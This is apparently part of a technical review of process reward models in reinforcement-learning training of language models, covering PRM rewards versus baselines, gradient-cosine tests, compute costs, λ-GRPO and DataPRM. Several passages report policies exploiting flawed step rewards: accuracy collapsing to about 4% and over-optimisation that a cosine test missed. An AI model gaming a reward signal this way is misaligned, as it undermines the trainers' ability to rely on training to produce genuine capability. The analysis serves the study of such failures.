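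### The same PRM as a reward and as a baseline

The same paper's appendices include a small test of a learned PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which stayed frozen during training. The test again used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy, with three seeds and the same token budget.

| Use of the PRM | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (final answers only) | 40.8% |
| Its step scores are the reward | 4.3% |
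| Its step scores and the final answer are the reward | 4.0% |
| Its score is a baseline for the final-answer reward | about 40.6% |

When the step scores were the only reward, the policy stopped putting its final answers in a box. That alone probably can't explain the collapse, because the checker accepted the last number in an unboxed answer. Adding the outcome reward didn't help.

The third use is safe because of where the score enters the update. As a reward, the PRM scores what the policy has just written. As a baseline, it scores only the text before that point, and this score is subtracted from the final reward. Suppose the policy continues with step X 80% of the time and step Y 20% of the time. In a simple policy-gradient update, sampling X raises the log-odds of X by 0.2 times the advantage, and sampling Y lowers them by 0.8 times the advantage. If the PRM gives the two steps scores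 of s_X and s_Y and these are the reward, the average change is

0.8 × 0.2 × s_X − 0.2 × 0.8 × s_Y = 0.16 × (s_X − s_Y)

so the policy moves towards whichever step the PRM prefers, rightly or wrongly. A baseline b has the same value for both steps, because it depends only on the text before them. Subtracting it changes the average update by

−b × (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8) = 0

When the PRM is used as a baseline, the policy gains nothing by writing text that the PRM overrates, however wrong the PRM is. A good baseline can still speed up learning by reducing noise. If the PRM rates a half-finished answer at 0.9 and the answer then fails, the next step gets an advantage of −0.9, compared with only −0.1 if the rating had been 0.1.

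In this test, the baseline brought no measurable benefit. Its accuracy was 0.2 points lower than that of outcome-only training, with an interval for the difference from −2.3 to +1.8. The token budget leaves out the PRM's own computation, so the method would probably look worse at equal GPU time.

Three seeds are enough to establish a fall of 36 points, but they don't show what caused it. The reward runs used GRPO's process-supervised form, which sums standardised step scores, so this way of combining scores may have contributed to the fall along with the PRM. A second experiment in the paper used changes in this PRM's score as credit, alongside the outcome reward. With a small weight on this credit, accuracy was 0.9 points below outcome-only training, which could easily be chance, and with ten times that weight it was 13.3 points below. The cuts between segments didn't match the step boundaries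 the PRM was trained on, which may have made its scores less reliable.

### A failure that gradient tests missed

Before a full training run, researchers can test a step reward on one batch by comparing the direction of its update with the direction that would raise accuracy, estimated from separate samples. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Singh and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.84 for their sampled step reward, compared with about 0 when they shuffled its values within each answer.

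This reward still sharply reduced accuracy when its weight was five times that of the ordinary advantage. In one run, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, while answer length stayed within 1% of the length in runs with a small weight. The cosine never fell below 0.969 in the tested checkpoints. Over eight seeds, accuracy was 12.4 points lower with the large weight than with outcome-only training.

The test can't detect when the step reward is weighted too heavily. To isolate what step credit adds, it first removes any part of the update that could have come from reweighting whole answers, which includes the entire outcome-only update. It then measures what is left with a cosine, which doesn't depend on size, so multiplying the step reward by five wouldn't change the result. The test also describes only one small step from one policy, whereas training takes many steps with an optimiser that rescales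 them.

Other measurements did show the problem, so an unchanged average length is weak evidence that a step reward is harmless. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its word choices are, rose from 0.21 to 0.58, and its KL divergence from the starting policy was about 30 times as large as in the small-weight runs. Singh and colleagues think this is consistent with over-optimising the step reward but don't claim to have shown it. One control supports their view. At a weight of four, the real step reward lowered accuracy by 7.4 points more than its shuffled version did, so adding large random numbers to the advantages can't fully explain the drop.

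A test that accounts for noise and token use correctly ranked the rewards with one, two and four continuations. But it overestimated accuracy after training by about one to two points, an error as large as most of the gains researchers hope to find.

### What would a learned PRM cost?

The matched-compute results are strong evidence about sampled step rewards, but only for models of up to 4 billion parameters giving answers of at most 768 tokens to mathematics problems with numeric answers. The training runs were also short, since the compute budget allowed only about 50 updates with the most compute-intensive reward. The results are much weaker evidence about learned PRMs, which need a very different amount of compute.

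A PRM that outputs scores directly needs to read an answer only once. As a rule of thumb, generating or reading a token takes two arithmetic operations per model parameter, and training on it takes six, so an outcome-only update takes about eight operations per policy parameter for each token. A PRM the same size as the policy adds two, or 25%. A 7-billion-parameter PRM more than doubles the computation needed to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but this is still far below the elevenfold increase in tokens from sampling four continuations at five cuts. These are rough estimates, since real GPU time depends on the hardware and software.

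By this estimate, PURE could keep its advantage if methods were compared by compute instead of number of updates. Its policy and PRM were of similar size, so 30% as many updates, each using 1.25 times the compute, would take about 38% of the total compute. Training the PRM takes additional compute, although other projects can reuse the model. This is the most favourable case, and it is based on the number of updates, not measured time. The PRPO experiments didn't match even the number of updates.

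Generative PRMs use more compute because they write a critique of each step. If each critique is as long as the step it assesses, the PRM generates as many tokens as the policy does, and each token takes about as much compute if the two models are the same size. Writing a long critique of each step could take as much compute as sampling continuations.

### Step credit from final answers alone

Outcome-only GRPO also assigns separate credit to some steps, without extra computation. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that this happens whenever several answers to a problem begin with the same tokens.

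In the earlier GRPO example with four answers, A was right and had an advantage of +1.73, while B, C and D were wrong and had −0.58 each. Suppose A and B open with the same step and then diverge. The update raises the probability of that step because of A and lowers it because of B, for an average advantage of (1.73 − 0.58) / 2 = +0.58. A step reward equal to the success rate of the answers that share the step, here 1/2, would give the same result:

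(0.5 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +0.58

After the answers diverge, answer A's tokens get +1.73 and answer B's get −0.58. The group thus serves as a set of continuations sampled from the shared step. The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight, with no division by answer length, and that training uses each batch for only one update.

Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that at least two answers shared an opening in 99.8% of groups of six and in every group of 36. These figures overstate the effect, because two answers that share only their first word count as overlapping. The proportion of each answer that overlaps with others is more informative, and it rose during training as the policy's answers became more alike. Tokens that appear in only one answer still get the same credit as the final result. Deliberately sampling continuations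 can therefore add information about later steps, but near the start of an answer, shared openings already provide some of the information it would add.

This implied credit can also penalize a good opening. In Sullivan and Koller's example, the best answer in a group shares its opening with two bad ones. The average for these three answers is below the group's average, so the update makes the opening less likely, and the effect is three times as strong because three answers contain it. Their method, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it. This added about ten seconds to a whole training run.

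λ-GRPO reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many steps as ordinary GRPO. On five mathematics tests, the average for the distilled Qwen model rose from 48.4% to 55.8% without a KL penalty and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. The first comparison flatters the method, since ordinary GRPO had made the model worse than it was before training (51.8%). In the second, 3.0 of the 3.5 points come from solving three more AIME problems and two more AMC problems. For a small Llama model, the average rose by 1.6 points without the penalty and fell by 0.2 with it. The speed is promising, but these results don't show a reliable gain in final accuracy.

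### When the policy never finds the answer

The theoretical case for step rewards is strongest on problems the policy almost never solves. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the answers get the same outcome reward, so comparing answers that share opening steps assigns no credit to individual steps.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, compare outcome rewards with rewards for each step in a simplified language model. Suppose a problem has one correct answer of 20 tokens, and the base model, the policy before reinforcement learning, gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 when the text so far is right. It then writes the whole answer correctly with probability 0.5²⁰, so training with an outcome reward needs roughly a million samples to get one success. If a reward checks every token, the policy can find each correct token in about two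 tries and keep it before moving on to the next, so it needs about 40 tries in total.

In the general result, the number of reward checks with an outcome reward depends on the probability that the base model gives to whole correct answers. To bring the average error below ε, training needs about

(1/Q + 1/ε) / γ²

checks, leaving out logarithmic factors. Q is the probability that the base model exceeds on all but a share ε of problems, and γ measures how clearly the model's features separate right tokens from wrong ones. If the base model is no better than guessing on the hardest problems, Q is k^(−N) for answers of N tokens with k choices each, so the cost grows exponentially with length. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case no learning algorithm can do much better, which makes this a barrier set by the base model and not a weakness of one training method. With token-level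 rewards, the first term becomes about N/Q′, where Q′ is the corresponding probability for the least likely correct token. Even for a model that guesses at random, N/Q′ is only N × k.

The theory assumes that only the model's last layer learns, that each problem has exactly one correct answer, and that the process reward is always right about whether the text so far matches that answer. Such a reward is effectively an answer key that the policy can search token by token. Real problems have many valid solutions, and learned PRMs make mistakes. The theory therefore shows how valuable accurate step information could be, but not that current PRMs provide it.

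On the hardest problems, sampled continuations can't be used to tell which steps are better. If the policy never succeeds from any point in its answer, every step gets an estimate of 0. Singh and colleagues tested something close to this by choosing problems on which 89% of groups had identical results, nearly always failures. Over three seeds, outcome-only training gained 2.6 points, while training with the sampled step reward lost 1.7. Having a stronger model write the continuations would help only if that model could finish the solutions. A specialised mathematics model they tried succeeded on just 13% of these prompts.

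Step scores should be most useful when the scorer has information that the policy's own samples don't provide. This information could come from human labels, a stronger model, a reference solution or a program that checks intermediate results. The policy must also be able to write a better next step often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Data analysis, where steps can be checked by running code

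Data-analysis agents are a plausible case. These language models answer questions about files by writing code, running it and reading the output. Qiu, Du and colleagues (*Rewarding the Scientific Process*, 2026) found that three general PRMs judged such work poorly. When the PRMs chose among several attempts at each task, they did no better than taking the most common answer.

The PRMs missed silent errors, where the code runs but the result is wrong. In one example, an agent claimed to have drawn a risk zone of 5.5 kilometres around planned roads and saved the map, but the zone was missing from it. The PRMs also penalised useful exploration. An agent that guesses a column name and gets an error message has learned something about the file and can correct itself at the next step, but the PRMs often treated the error as a failure.

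Qiu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM, DataPRM, on more than 7,000 examples to deal with both problems. It can run its own code to check the data and intermediate results for evidence that isn't in the agent's text. It also uses three verdicts instead of two, so it can treat a correctable error differently from one that ruins the analysis. Agents trained by reinforcement learning with DataPRM scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two data-analysis tests, outperforming agents trained on outcomes alone.

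This is encouraging evidence that step rewards can help outside mathematics, and the ability to run code is a good reason to think they might. But a PRM that writes and runs code to check each step uses much more computation than one that reads an answer once. A test of whether the extra computation is worthwhile would need to give the outcome-only agents the same total GPU time, including the time DataPRM spends on its checks.
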